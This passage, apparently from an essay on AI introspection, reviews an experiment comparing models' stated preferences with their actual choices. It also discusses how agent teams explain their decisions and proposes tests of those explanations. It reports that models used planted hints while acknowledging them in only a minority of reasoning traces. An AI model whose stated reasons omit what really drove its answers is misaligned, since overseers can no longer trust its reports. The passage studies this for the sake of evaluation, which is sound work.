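where s₁ to s₅ are the machine's scores for noise, price and three other features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and p₁ to p₅ are how much he cares about each. The models received only pairs of products and the right choices, never the weights. The weights were random, so common sense about washing machines was no help.

In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as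 well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

The researchers then looked inside the models and found that as the reports improved, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers, perhaps because the components that produce language could use it there. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, they also measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical. Accurate reports thus tended to draw on the same source as the choices, unlike inaccurate ones.

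The setting is narrow, since the preferences belonged to invented characters and came from training, without any deliberation by the model. As Singh and colleagues point out about an earlier version of the experiment, the model may be reporting stored knowledge about itself rather than monitoring its decisions as it makes them. Even so, the gap between 0.82 and 0.25 shows that a model can act consistently on preferences that it describes almost at random.

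### When a team explains its decisions

A team's explanation of its decision may misstate why its members voted as they did, and may also leave out how their votes produced the decision.

The first difficulty, already familiar from single models, is that stated reasons can omit what influenced an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A log of such reasons will contain the same omissions. If each assessor's stated reason is its real one 70% of the time, independently of the others, then both reasons behind a two-to-one verdict will be real only 49% of the time, so even a complete and untampered log would give the wrong explanation about half the time.

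A member's mistake about itself does little harm if the team would have reached the same verdict without its vote.

The second difficulty can arise even when every member understands its own vote perfectly. Under the sequential priority rule, the team might refuse a release because someone put the question of release first on the agenda. Each assessor could give a true account of its vote, but none would mention the agenda, which might not appear in the log either. Logs can also omit other causes, such as a summary that dropped an objection before the assessors saw it, or a time limit that ended the discussion. Improving the introspection of individual agents would not reveal these causes.

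Lindsey's condition of internality also becomes harder to apply. A message between two assessors is output for one and input for the other, but it is internal to the team. When the reviewer reads the log, one part of the team responds to the state of another, so in a sense the team is consulting itself. The team has no private access, however, because an outsider with the same log could learn just as much. But the outsider lacks the authority to change the team's view by reaching a conclusion. If a team has any special knowledge of its own judgments, that knowledge is more likely to come from this authority than from a better view of its own workings.

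Of the team experiments described so far, the simulated trading firm comes closest to comparing a team's explanation with the real cause, because the researchers had planted each fault. The agents' independent reports beat the outside model, but that may be because the team pooled twelve opinions while the outside model had only one, rather than because insiders know more. The agents were also looking for a faulty member, not explaining how the team had reached a decision.

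A fuller test would borrow from Atkinson and colleagues. Engineers could give the release team many similar changes while varying the evidence of security, the deadline, the order of the questions and which assessor spoke first. The effect of a near deadline on the team's decisions would be

P(release | deadline near) − P(release | deadline far)

with everything else the same. They would then ask the team to explain its decisions and compare the weight it gave each factor with the measured effects. If the team released 70% of changes when the deadline was near and 40% when it was far, but almost never mentioned deadlines, its explanations would be leaving out a major cause. The engineers should put the same questions to an outside model that had only the log. If the outsider did as well, the team's account of itself would be no more than a careful reading of its own records.
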